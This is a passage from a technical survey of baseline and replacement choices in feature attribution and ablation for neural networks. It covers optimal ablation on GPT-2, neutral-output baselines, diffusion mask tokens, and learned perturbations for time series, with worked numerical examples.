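The proof that no other independent replacement has a smaller gap takes a few lines. Let A be any replacement that is independent of X, whether fixed or random. Consider only the cases in which A takes a particular value a. Because of independence, the inputs in these cases have the same distribution as before, so their average loss is g(a). The overall gap is the average of these losses over the values of A, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

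$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(A, X_{-i}),\, f(X)\bigr)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[g(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; g(a^*)$$

Without independence the first step fails. The replacement A = Xᵢ, for instance, puts the original value back and has a gap of zero.

Li and Janson conclude that if a replacement has a larger gap than a\*, all of the excess comes from spoofing, since a\* carries no more information about the input and does less harm. The optimal gap can still include some spoofing if every available value gives the network false information.

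There is no general formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. The guarantee therefore holds only to the extent that the search gets close to the minimum. When they learn a mask at the same time, they update a constant only from cases where it fully replaces the original value, because partial mixtures would pull it towards a value that works well when blended with the original. DiffMask trains its baseline on both partial mixtures and complete replacements.

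The guarantee also applies to one choice of masked variables at a time. Li and Janson say their method is compatible with Shapley values, but the best constants depend on which other variables are masked, and a Shapley value uses masked samples for all 2ⁿ subsets. A single baseline vector cannot be expected to be optimal for every subset.

### Tests on two GPT-2 models

Li and Janson measured the gaps on a name-completion task for GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should answer "John". They disabled each of the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn, using six kinds of replacement.

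Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with the one it has when the names in the sentence are changed at random. The replacement therefore avoids most contradictions with the rest of the sentence. Li and Janson consider this probably the best earlier measure of deletion where a suitable sentence exists. It is not total ablation, because the replacement depends on the prompt.

| Replacement | Mean loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
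|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from another random prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

The proof already implies that the gap is smaller with the optimal constant than with zero, the mean or a random draw, and the experiment measures how much smaller. For the median component, a better constant removes two thirds of the loss under mean ablation, so by Li and Janson's argument that part of the loss was spoofing. The ranking of components also changes, and under the optimal constant it comes closest to the ranking under counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation is itself only another method, so this agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct. The two methods give gaps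 of similar size for the median component, but the mean gap is more than eight times larger under counterfactual ablation, so they must differ greatly for some components.

A second experiment replaces part of the input. It uses causal tracing, a method Meng and colleagues developed to find where a language model recalls a fact. The method hides the subject of a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores individual internal activations and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. The original method hides the subject by adding strong random noise to its token embeddings. Li and Janson instead replaced those embeddings with a learned constant in the larger GPT-2-XL. They trained the constant on 60 percent of the prompts and tested it on the other 40 percent.

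On the test prompts, the constant lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6 to 8.7 percent, while noise lowered it only to 12.3 percent. The larger drop from the constant does not contradict the proof, which covers only independent replacements, because the noisy embeddings still contain the original ones. Li and Janson also trained the constant to minimise the loss after restoring an internal component, not the loss with the subject simply hidden. The drop to 8.7 percent is therefore neither the smallest possible nor a clean measure of how much the model relies on the subject.

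The choice of replacement also changed the tracing results. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered as much as 42.6 percent of the lost probability with the constant, but at most 20.2 percent with noise. For a group of middle layers that seem to matter little, average recovery was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. The learned constant therefore distinguishes more clearly between layers where the model does and does not seem to recall the fact, although this cannot be checked because the true locations are unknown.

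### Fewest interactions or least loss

The least-loss constant is generally not the value that leaves the fewest interactions. The following calculation is new and uses the product function of Ren and colleagues, f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), for which the sparsest baseline value of x_p is 2. Suppose that x_q keeps its actual value and a constant a replaces x_p. The error in the output is

$$w(a-2)(x_q-3) - w(x_p-2)(x_q-3) = w(a - x_p)(x_q - 3)$$

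The number 2 has cancelled, so the value that switches off the product has no influence on the loss. With squared error as the loss, the average is

$$g(a) = w^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_q-3)^2 (a - x_p)^2\bigr]$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$a^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_q-3)^2\, x_p\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_q-3)^2\bigr]}$$

The constant a\* is a weighted mean of x_p. Inputs with x_q further from 3 get more weight, because an error in x_p then has a larger effect on the output. For a data set with three equally common inputs, (3, 4), (5, 5) and (4, 3), the weights are 1, 4 and 0, so a\* = (3 + 20)/5 = 4.6.

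| Value in place of x_p | Reason for choosing it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Convention | 36.3w² |
| 2 | Fewest interaction effects | 12.3w² |
| 4 | Ordinary mean | 1.67w² |
| 4.6 | Least loss | 1.07w² |

The difference can reverse the sign of an attribution score. For the input (3, 4), with a baseline value of 3 for x_q, the Shapley value of x_p is w/2 if the baseline value of x_p is 2 and −0.8w if it is 4.6. The sign changes because an x_p of 3 raises the output compared with a baseline of 2, which switches the product off, but lowers it compared with a baseline of 4.6, which represents a typical input.

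The two criteria agree only if the weighted mean equals 2. If x_p and x_q are independent, the weights have no effect and a\* is the ordinary mean. This matches Li and Janson's result that the mean is optimal under squared error if the output is linear in the replaced value and the coefficients do not depend on that value. They present their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

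The same data show why separately optimised constants do not form an optimal baseline vector. The best constant for x_q alone is 61/14, or about 4.36. With both constants in place, the output is always about 3.53w, whereas the best fixed output is the average output, 2.33w. The squared error is therefore 8.3w², compared with a minimum of 6.9w². Many pairs of constants reach that minimum, so minimising the loss with both variables masked does not determine a unique baseline either.

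The value 2 comes from the formula, while 4.6 depends on the data and would change if the clinic or company using the network began to see different cases.

### Whether least loss means least information

Li and Janson suggest that an optimal constant either conveys a lack of information or is a compromise between many possible inputs. They also acknowledge that no such value may exist for a component that normally carries strong and exact information. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if either of two detectors is triggered, and all four combinations are equally common. If the first detector is masked, a value of ½ would give the smallest squared error. But a detector can only be triggered or not, and those two values have the same loss. Either one gives the alarm a definite reading for the first detector that is wrong half the time.

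When the network can hedge between classes, its best prediction follows their frequencies in the data. Suppose one of the two inputs in Li and Janson's example makes up 90 percent of the data. Without the deciding component, the best output is 90 percent for that input's class and 10 percent for the other, with an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for equal probabilities. A constant that produces this 90–10 output contains no information about the current input, but it does convey which class is more common.

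This matters when the aim is to explain a single prediction. Suppose that in 97 of 100 cases only the first detector is triggered, and that each of the other three combinations occurs once. If the alarm's formula, 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), also accepts intermediate values, the constant that minimizes the loss for the first detector is 97/98, which is close to 1 (triggered). Masking the detector when it alone has set off the alarm lowers the output by only about 0.01. Its score is near zero even though it caused the alarm, because the constant is almost the same as the detector's usual value.

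A constant baseline can still carry whatever the inputs have in common, because independence only rules out information about how one input differs from the others. In the extreme case of a data set with one input, that input is itself a constant and passes the test of independence, but using it as the baseline removes nothing. The least-loss criterion can favour such a baseline, as can the count of interactions.

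A learned constant could also restore a prediction by activating parts of the network that normally play no role in it. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many unused mechanisms would waste capacity. To test it, they kept 400 to 500 randomly chosen connections out of the 32,491 in GPT-2-small and replaced the rest. On the name task, the loss was 2.72 with optimised constants, 4.53 with means and 6.53 with values from other prompts. Keeping a similar number of connections selected for the task gave a loss of 0.18.

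Optimised constants therefore cannot make arbitrary connections perform the task, but they still reduce the loss of random connections by about 40 percent compared with means. Less spoofing may explain this, but the constants may also encode something that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word is a name. The test does not distinguish between these explanations. Li and Janson trained the constants for only 200 steps in this comparison, instead of the usual 10,000, although in a smaller check longer training made little difference for the random connections.

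Even a good constant removes different amounts of information from different inputs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study pairs of true and false statements that are otherwise worded alike. For a component with the value s on one statement and s′ on its partner, they place any replacement v on a scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - s - s'}{s - s'}$$

(The formula is a rearranged version of theirs.) A λ of 1 leaves the original value in place, 0 puts the component midway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For example, a constant of 2 gives λ = 0 if the original value is 3 and the partner's is 1. If they are 5 and 1, λ is −0.5, so the component points towards the opposite answer. If they are 2 and 0, λ is 1, and the constant leaves the original value unchanged.

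Ahmad and colleagues discuss zero, mean and resampled values, but the formula applies to any fixed replacement, including an optimised one. They experimented on internal components and found that many later parts of the network respond roughly in proportion to λ. The same arithmetic applies to an input variable. The average loss can be small even if the constant changed nothing on some inputs and shifted the model towards a different answer on others.

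### Rival replacements since 2025

Later work on internal components treats the optimal constant as one option among several. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task, includes it as a comparison. The main evaluation uses values from counterfactual inputs, following earlier arguments that a component should take only values it would have on some input. A learned constant may not be such a value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists optimal ablation as an alternative and describes zero as arbitrary, but uses zero for its main experiments and the mean to check them.

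Counterfactual inputs work best when the two sentences match token by token, which is easy to arrange if only a name changes. But Li and Janson point out that adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position. A value taken from the second sentence would then often belong to a different word. Constants avoid this problem because the same constant can be used at every position, with no matching sentence needed.

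Another solution is to train the network to recognise a value that means "missing". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at any position. Its mask embedding comes to represent the absence of information, so it can be the baseline for integrated gradients without a separate search. Li and Janson agree that such training can prevent spoofing. However, they expect a network that learns to handle missing parts to spread its computation over more components, which would make it harder to interpret.

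Most language models predict the next word and, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have no trained baseline of this kind. A zero embedding or a padding token is out of distribution for them and does not signal that information is missing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless replaces words with a fixed mask token, which it calls standard for text and free of out-of-distribution artefacts. Whether a mask token is neutral and avoids these artefacts depends on how each model was trained, not on the token's name.

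## Baselines to which the model responds neutrally

A third way to define an empty input is by the network's response to it. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) distinguishes inputs that are uninformative to people from those that are uninformative relative to the data or to the model. A black image looks empty to a person, but it is a clear example of one class for a network trained to tell black images from white ones. The average training image describes the data, but the network's output on it need not be neutral.

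The criterion requires a definition of a neutral response. Researchers have proposed defining it as an output at the decision threshold, equal probabilities for all classes, or a lack of active features inside the network. An input that meets one of these definitions may not meet the others.

### An output at the decision threshold

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call an output value α neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the prediction lies above or below it. If a bank refuses a loan whenever the predicted probability of default exceeds 20 percent, α is 0.2. With a baseline for which the network outputs α, the Shapley values add up to v(x_N) − α, so they divide the difference between an applicant's prediction and the threshold among the variables. With a zero baseline, they would divide the difference between the prediction and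 whatever the network outputs for an all-zero input.

The threshold alone does not determine a baseline. The following small classifier is a new example. It predicts default from debt x₁ and income x₂, both measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and its log-odds are

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 8$$

With a threshold of 50 percent, every point on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 8 is neutral. An applicant with x = (7, 2) has log-odds of 4, or a 98 percent probability of default. Three neutral baselines explain this prediction differently:

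| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Shapley value of debt | Shapley value of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 50% | 6 | −2 |
| (6, 4) | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| (8, 8) | 50% | −2 | 6 |

The scores are in log-odds and add up to 4 in each row, but both variables change sign.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a second condition, which they call fairness. Each variable takes a value at a matching position in its own distribution. Let C_j⁻¹(p) be the value below which a share p of the data for variable j lies, and let θ_j be the variable's weight in a single-layer network. The fair baselines are

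$$x_j^p = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0 \\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad 0 \le p \le 1$$

As p rises, every variable moves in the direction that raises the output. The search starts at p = 0, where the output is lowest, and increases p in small steps until the output is within a tolerance ε of α. If the activation function and the distributions are continuous, the output passes through every value between its lowest and highest, so a solution exists. The proof does not cover binary variables, because their distributions are discontinuous.

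If debt and income are spread evenly over their scales in the example, the fair baselines are (10p, 10 − 10p) and the log-odds are 30p − 18. The search stops at p = 0.6, giving the baseline (6, 4). If incomes were instead spread evenly from 0 to 20, the search would stop at p = 0.7 with the baseline (7, 6), and the same applicant's debt would score 0 instead of 2. The network is the same in both cases, so the explanation depends partly on the population used to define fairness.

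In a network with hidden layers, increasing a variable can raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others. Izzo and colleagues therefore treat every hidden unit as a small single-layer network. Starting from the output, they find the values of the last hidden layer that give α, then use each of these values as the target for the layer before. They copy each hidden unit once for every unit it feeds, because the copies may need different targets. Two hidden layers of ten units give 100 baselines, and three give 1,000. The Shapley calculation uses all of them at once in an expanded version of the network, so a masked variable can have a different value for each copy of a first-layer unit. No single vector b represents this replacement, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

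They tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets and on records of credit card clients. As they replaced variables in order of importance, only the neutral baseline brought the average absolute log-odds steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. The steady decline is more informative than the end point, which follows from the design because a fully masked input has an output of 0.5 and so log-odds of 0. In a separate test, they replaced the highest-ranked variables with averages, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. The neutral baseline did best on the credit data, but draws from the marginal distribution did best on the synthetic data.

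### Equal probability for every class

With more than two classes there is often no single threshold, so Tan looks for the input on which the network is most uncertain. The measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all C classes have probability 1/C:

$$b = \arg\max_x H\bigl(p(x)\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

For each network, gradient ascent finds one input that gives every class the same predicted probability, and this input can serve as the baseline for all the network's predictions. If a bank refuses loans when the predicted probability of default is above 20 percent, this baseline would have a predicted probability of 50 percent, well above the threshold, so the bank would refuse the loan. An input with equal class probabilities lies on the decision threshold only if there are two classes and the threshold is 1/2.

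Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which a known subset of the variables determined the label. For each candidate value, Tan filled the whole baseline with it, computed integrated gradients and compared the scores with the correct ones. The error was lowest near the value with the highest entropy. Zero also worked well for some networks trained on handwritten digits, apparently because their entropy peaked near zero. In two networks whose entropy peaked elsewhere, the best baseline values shifted in the same direction as the peak. Because the correct scores were unknown for these networks, "best" meant agreement with a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, including integrated gradients itself.

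Results from comparing full baselines are mixed. On a fully connected network for digits, the maximum-entropy input had a higher mean score than zero (0.321 against 0.272), but on a convolutional network for the same task it scored lower (0.511 against 0.531). On a larger network for small colour photographs, Gaussian noise scored slightly higher than the maximum-entropy input (0.451 against 0.445). The test favours the method, because it replaces pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline and measures the resulting rise in entropy.

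High entropy can also occur either because the network detects no evidence for any class or because it detects equally strong evidence for several. For example, a cat-or-dog classifier could assign equal probabilities to a picture of a cat beside a dog, but a patch from that picture might contain the cat's ear. Replacing a masked region with that patch would add evidence for "cat".

### An image that activates no features

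Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, avoid this balance of evidence by examining the features that enter the classifier's last layer. To compute the class scores, this layer multiplies a vector of features h by a matrix W and adds a vector of constants, the bias c. They look for an image on which h is zero, so that no feature contributes to any class.

They optimise the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. The magnitudes r stay fixed at their average over the data set, and gradient descent adjusts only the phases φ:

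$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \bigl\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\|_2^2, \qquad b = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

Here 𝓕⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to the features h. The fixed magnitudes give the baseline the same overall mix of coarse shapes and fine detail as ordinary photographs. If they were not fixed, the optimiser could bring the features to zero with a pattern unlike any natural image.

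A baseline that produces zero features does not necessarily produce equal class probabilities. The class scores are Wh + c, so they equal the bias c when h = 0. In a three-class network with biases of 0, 0 and 2, the third class would get a probability of 79 percent. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the bias remains, although they also want an image made entirely of the baseline to give nearly equal scores to all classes. The objective achieves this only if the biases are nearly equal. Equal probabilities do not imply zero features either, because a feature with the same weight for every class can be strongly active without changing the probabilities.

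Picard and colleagues argue that the baseline must depend on the model because networks differ in what they respond to. When they gave ResNet50V2, a standard image classifier, images consisting only of a common baseline, such as a single colour or noise, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. They also optimised zero-feature images for nine networks trained or fine-tuned on the ImageNet photo collection. These images varied greatly with the architecture, the training data and how the training images had been altered.

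However, they argue that the baseline must not depend on the image being explained. Their example is a classifier that recognises a husky from the snow behind it. A generative model used to fill in the masked background would probably generate more snow, preserving the evidence that masking should remove. If the dog were masked, the model might replace it with snow too, which would add evidence. A zero-feature image is computed without using the photograph, so it also meets Li and Janson's requirement that the baseline be independent of the input.

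Picard and colleagues developed the baseline for Insertion and Deletion tests of attribution methods, whose results depend on the replacement, but they note that masking-based attribution could use it too. They compared it with eleven existing replacements on two properties:

- **Information removal**, measured by how far the class scores fall as the baseline replaces more of the image.
- **Distance from the training distribution**, measured between the network's features for the altered image and those for the nearest training example.

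Existing replacements that removed more information also moved images further from the training data. The zero-feature image improved this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

Part of this advantage follows from the objective. When the baseline replaces the whole image, the features are close to zero, so the class scores are close to the bias. The distance in feature space to the nearest training example is then at most about the length of the shortest feature vector in the training data, but the image can still look nothing like a photograph. The scores for partly replaced images are better evidence, because the objective does not determine them.

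Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best baseline image, since the problem has many local minima. They also expect some trade-off to remain for any baseline that doesn't depend on the input image, because pasting in a fixed patch breaks the structure around it. They consider current image-dependent replacements too unreliable for testing attributions but don't rule out better ones.

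### A neutral prediction without a fixed baseline

Martino and Tschiatschek adopt Tan's definition of neutrality but fix only the prediction. Their method, FRInGe, starts at the input to be explained and gradually changes it until the network's prediction approaches 1/C for every class. It therefore has no baseline image to choose in advance. The target predictions along the way lie on the shortest path between the original prediction p and the uniform prediction q, with distance measured as

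$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_c\, q_c}$$

FRInGe uses the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. At each step, it changes the input to move the model's prediction towards the next target, and limits on the step size keep the change small. It then adds up the gradients along the path and reverses the sign, as if the path had run from the neutral end to the original input. The resulting attributions sum to the difference in the explained class's score between the original input and the end point actually reached.

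The end point serves as a baseline, but it differs for each input and is often not neutral. With one of the step limits switched off, the prediction at the end point had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform of 0.148 for ResNet-18 and 2.435 for ResNet-50. Spreading the probability evenly over only 88 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give a divergence of 2.435. Switching the limit on makes the numerical sum along the path more accurate but tends to leave the prediction at the end point further from uniform.

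A network can also respond neutrally to an image that is almost intact. In one example, Martino and Tschiatschek ran a simpler version of the method without its geometric correction and smoothness penalties. The entropy changed substantially, but the picture still looked close to the original. Small, carefully chosen changes can have this effect on many image classifiers. If the picture shows a dog, the dog is still there even though the network no longer favours "dog", so this end point is a poor substitute for removing the dog to find out what happens without it. The full method adds penalties that favour smooth changes, but these rely on an assumption about images and would need a different form for tables or text.

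FRInGe had a higher average score than all ten other methods on five of six networks, in an Insertion test that also considers the size of the attribution scores. In the ablation study, the versions without smoothing did worse on this test, but every version moves towards the uniform prediction, so the study does not show how much the neutral reference contributes. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, which is 4.7 to 22.3 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

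Martino and Tschiatschek do not claim that the uniform prediction is always the right reference. A baseline could instead produce a tie between two classes, or a prediction that favours a chosen alternative. The explanation would then answer a different question, such as why the network chose "wolf" rather than "husky".

### A neutral whole with informative parts

Most masking methods mix the baseline with the original values and rarely give the network the baseline alone. A Shapley value for ten variables uses 1,024 masked samples, and a neutral baseline determines the output for only one of them, the sample in which every variable is masked. The next two examples, which are new, show what can happen in the others.

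Suppose a network detects an edge between two neighbouring patches with brightness x₁ and x₂. Its only feature is h = |x₁ − x₂|, and the log-odds of "edge" are 10h. A uniform grey baseline, (0.5, 0.5), has no active features and gives both classes a probability of 50 percent, so it is neutral under all three definitions. The input to be explained is a blank white image, (1, 1), which also has no active features. But masking one patch with the baseline puts white next to grey, which raises h to 0.5 and the probability of "edge" to 99 percent.

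Combining two featureless images has produced one with a strong feature. Occlusion gives each patch a score of −5, as if both were evidence against an edge. The Shapley values are 0 because the rise in the model's output when the first patch changes cancels the fall when the second does.

Such errors do not always cancel. A second network compares two patches with values between −1 and 1, and its log-odds for "same" are 4x₁x₂. The input is (−1, −1), and both baselines below give a probability of 50 percent:

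| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither variable present | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ present | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₂ present | 0 | −4 |
| Both present | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 2 | 0 |

With the baseline (1, 0), keeping only x₂ makes the network 98 percent confident that the patches differ, but one of the two values it compares is the baseline value of x₁. The two baselines are equally good under the definition based on equal probabilities, but (0, 0) is better by Ren and colleagues' count of interaction effects because it leaves one effect instead of two.

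Requiring every masked sample to be neutral would not fix this, because the remaining variables should be able to influence the output, or there would be nothing to attribute. The criterion lacks a target for the output when only some variables are present. The experiments of Izzo and colleagues and of Picard and colleagues include partly masked inputs, but each test replaces variables in particular orders and covers only a small share of the possible subsets.

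The objection applies less directly to integrated gradients, which changes all variables together and never pastes a single original patch into a baseline. But its intermediate inputs are still mixtures of the baseline and the original input, and the network may not respond neutrally to them even if it responds neutrally to the baseline.

### Training a network to recognise missing tokens

Training can provide the missing target, as it does for Steerling-8B, the diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that learns to fill in masked tokens. In the basic form of this training, a masking rate t is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each token is replaced by the mask token with probability t. If M is the set of masked positions and x_t the masked text, the loss is

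$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x,\,x_t}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

Steerling-8B draws a separate masking rate for each block of text, so its training includes texts with few, many or all tokens masked, in many combinations. This is the mask token's main advantage over an optimised neutral input, which the network may never have received alongside ordinary values.

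The loss also determines the best output on a partly masked text, which is the probability of each missing token given the visible ones. Masking an informative word should therefore move the prediction towards an average over the words that could have stood there, weighted by how well they fit the rest. This resembles drawing absent variables from the conditional distribution, except that the network makes the inference itself, without a second model. The predicted probabilities need not be equal, since even on a fully masked text a well-trained model should favour common words over rare ones.

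The guarantee is narrower for the attribution method that the paper uses. The paper computes integrated gradients along a straight line from the mask embedding to the embedding of the actual token, and describes this line as a path of states on which the model was trained. But in training, a position holds either the mask or a token, never a blend such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other, so training covers only the two ends of the path for each position. Replacing whole tokens with the mask would match the training more closely.

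This approach requires a different kind of language model from the start. Standard masked diffusion models reprocess the entire text at each generation step, which makes them slower than models of similar size that predict the next word. Steerling-8B reduces this recomputation by generating text in blocks and storing its calculations for earlier blocks. Its developers trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens and report average benchmark results within roughly 10 percent of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A separate component that routes predictions through human-readable concepts also affects these results, so they do not isolate the mask token's effect on performance.

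A network trained without a mask token has not learned to process one as missing information. One could fine-tune the network on masked inputs, but according to the paper, this would probably give weaker guarantees than masking throughout training. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the resulting scores would explain the new network and might not explain a decision already made with the old one, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

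## Replacement values generated for each input

A constant can be a poor replacement when the plausible value depends on the surrounding values. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, gives the example of a measurement that spikes at regular intervals and ends with one larger spike. The third spike only continues the pattern, so it probably has little influence on a prediction. But replacing it with a blur or an average leaves a gap in the pattern. If the network responds to the gap, the attribution method marks the spike as important. Enguehard would replace the spike with another spike.

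Replacing a spike with a generated one tests whether the network needs that particular spike, while replacing it with a flat line tests whether the network needs a spike at all, so the better replacement depends on the question. For example, a heart monitor that sounds an alarm when a beat is missing depends on the third beat, but replacing that beat with a similar one leaves the output unchanged and gives the beat a score near zero.

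### A generator trained with the mask

Enguehard's method builds on Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, developed by adapting learned masks from images to time series. Dynamask learns a mask value for each feature at each time step and replaces masked values with a blur over time or a moving average of the same feature:

$$b_{t,i} = \frac{x_{t-W,\,i} + \dots + x_{t,i} + \dots + x_{t+W,\,i}}{2W+1}$$

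The average covers only the window W, so it cannot reproduce a pattern that repeats over longer intervals. The sum also includes $x_{t,i}$ itself, so the replacement retains part of the masked value.

Enguehard replaces this formula with a recurrent network g, which processes the series step by step and outputs a replacement for every value. The masked series is

$$\hat{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot g_\theta(x), \qquad 0 \le m \le 1$$

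where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and θ stands for the generator's weights. The mask is necessary because a generator that rewrote the series freely could pack all the information into a few time steps, which would then look like the important ones.

A preservation objective for the mask and the generator would be

$$\min_{m,\,\theta}\; \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x), f(\hat{x})\bigr)$$

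The generator can defeat this objective by copying its input. If g(x) = x and every mask value is 0, both terms are at their minimum, and the mask marks every variable as unimportant whatever the network computes. (The baseline b = x defeats the count of interaction effects in the same way.) Enguehard therefore adds a penalty on the generator's output:

$$\min_{m,\,\theta}\; \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|g_\theta(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x), f(\hat{x})\bigr)$$

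The first term lowers the mask values and so moves the masked series towards the generator's output. The second pulls that output towards zero, which Enguehard treats as uninformative. The third keeps the prediction close to the original, which requires information to pass through either the mask or the generator. Both weights are 1 in the main experiments.

### Zero as the default

With the penalty, the generator should produce a third spike only if the network responds to its absence. If the network does not respond, replacing the spike with zeros leaves the prediction intact, so producing another one has no benefit. Zero is therefore the default baseline value, and the generator departs from it where zero would change the prediction.

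The penalty also makes copying cheap for values close to zero. A new example shows this for a network with one input and the output f(x) = x. With squared error as the loss, both weights at 1 and r for the generated value, the objective is

$$m + |r| + (1-m)^2 (x-r)^2$$

For x = 0.8, the main options have these costs:

| Solution | Mask value | Generated value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
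| Replace it with zero | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Best mixture with zero | 0.22 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Generate a reduced copy | 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The reduced copy gives the lowest loss, so the network's only variable receives a score of 0. The best mask value is 0 for any value between −1 and 1, but jumps above 0.5 beyond that range. In standardised data, every measurement within one standard deviation of the mean would thus receive a score of 0. Raising λ₂ to 10 means the copy adds too much to the loss at x = 0.8, and the best mask value becomes 0.22. A recurrent generator that shares its weights across time steps is more constrained than r is here, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

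### Results on simulated and clinical series

Enguehard first tested the method on 1,000 simulated series of 200 time steps and three features, generated by a hidden Markov model that switches at random between two unobserved states. The label depended on the second feature in one state and on the third in the other, while the first feature was irrelevant. The scores summarise precision and recall over a range of thresholds. Precision is the share of entries marked as important that truly are, and recall is the share of truly important entries that the method marks.

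The generator mainly improved precision. Its area under precision was 0.885, compared with 0.711 for Dynamask's fixed perturbations, while its area under recall was 0.781, compared with 0.763. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, scored higher on precision (0.932) but much lower on recall (0.438). These scores compare each explanation with the process that produced the labels, not with what the trained network learned, so a method can score lower because it correctly reveals a mistake in the network.

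On these data, with λ₁ = 1, reducing λ₂ from 1 to 0.1 lowered the recall from 0.75 to 0.08, as one would expect if the generator copied the input and left the mask almost empty. Raising λ₂ from 1 to 100 barely changed either score, even though such a heavy penalty keeps the generated values close to zero. This suggests that a zero baseline would have done about as well.

The clinical experiment directly compares the generator with a baseline of zero. Enguehard trained a network to predict deaths in hospital from 48 hourly measurements of intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database. Because the truly important variables are unknown, the test sets the 20 percent of values with the highest scores to zero. If the explanation is good, this should lower the network's accuracy and produce a high cross-entropy between the new and original predictions.

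| Replacement used to learn the mask | Accuracy after masking | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamask's fixed perturbations | 0.975 | 0.106 |
| Zero | 0.951 | 0.305 |
| Generator reading in both directions | 0.943 | 0.318 |
| Generator reading forwards only | 0.943 | 0.344 |

Using only zero as the replacement value gives more than four fifths of the rise in cross-entropy from Dynamask to the best generator. Not all of this rise comes from the baseline, because the zero version also drops Dynamask's constraint on how much of the input to keep. Enguehard's explanation is that zero in these normalised data is the average over all patients, whereas Dynamask used each patient's own average, which hardly differs from the actual value if a measurement is stable.

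The test favours masks learned with zeros, since it also replaces values with zeros. When the test used each patient's average instead, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were small, with cross-entropies of 0.097 for Dynamask, 0.116 for masks learned with zeros, and 0.118 and 0.122 for the two generators.

Changing the weights had a larger effect than adding the generator. With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 10, the cross-entropy reached 0.540. But the same low λ₁ reduced precision to about 0.5 on the simulated data, so Enguehard advises caution with it. Someone explaining a real network usually doesn't know which variables are truly important, and so can't measure precision to choose between such settings.

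The masks gave higher scores to measurements from later in the patient's stay. Masking the last 12 hours turned every positive prediction negative, which supported this result. However, a mask value shows only how much a variable matters, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### Contrastive replacements

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* that a learned replacement can fail by staying so close to the original that it still reveals the class, or by lying near zero where real series never do. In one of their experiments, Enguehard's generator produced values close to zero. Their method, ContraLSP, trains a generator to produce values resembling a different kind of series.

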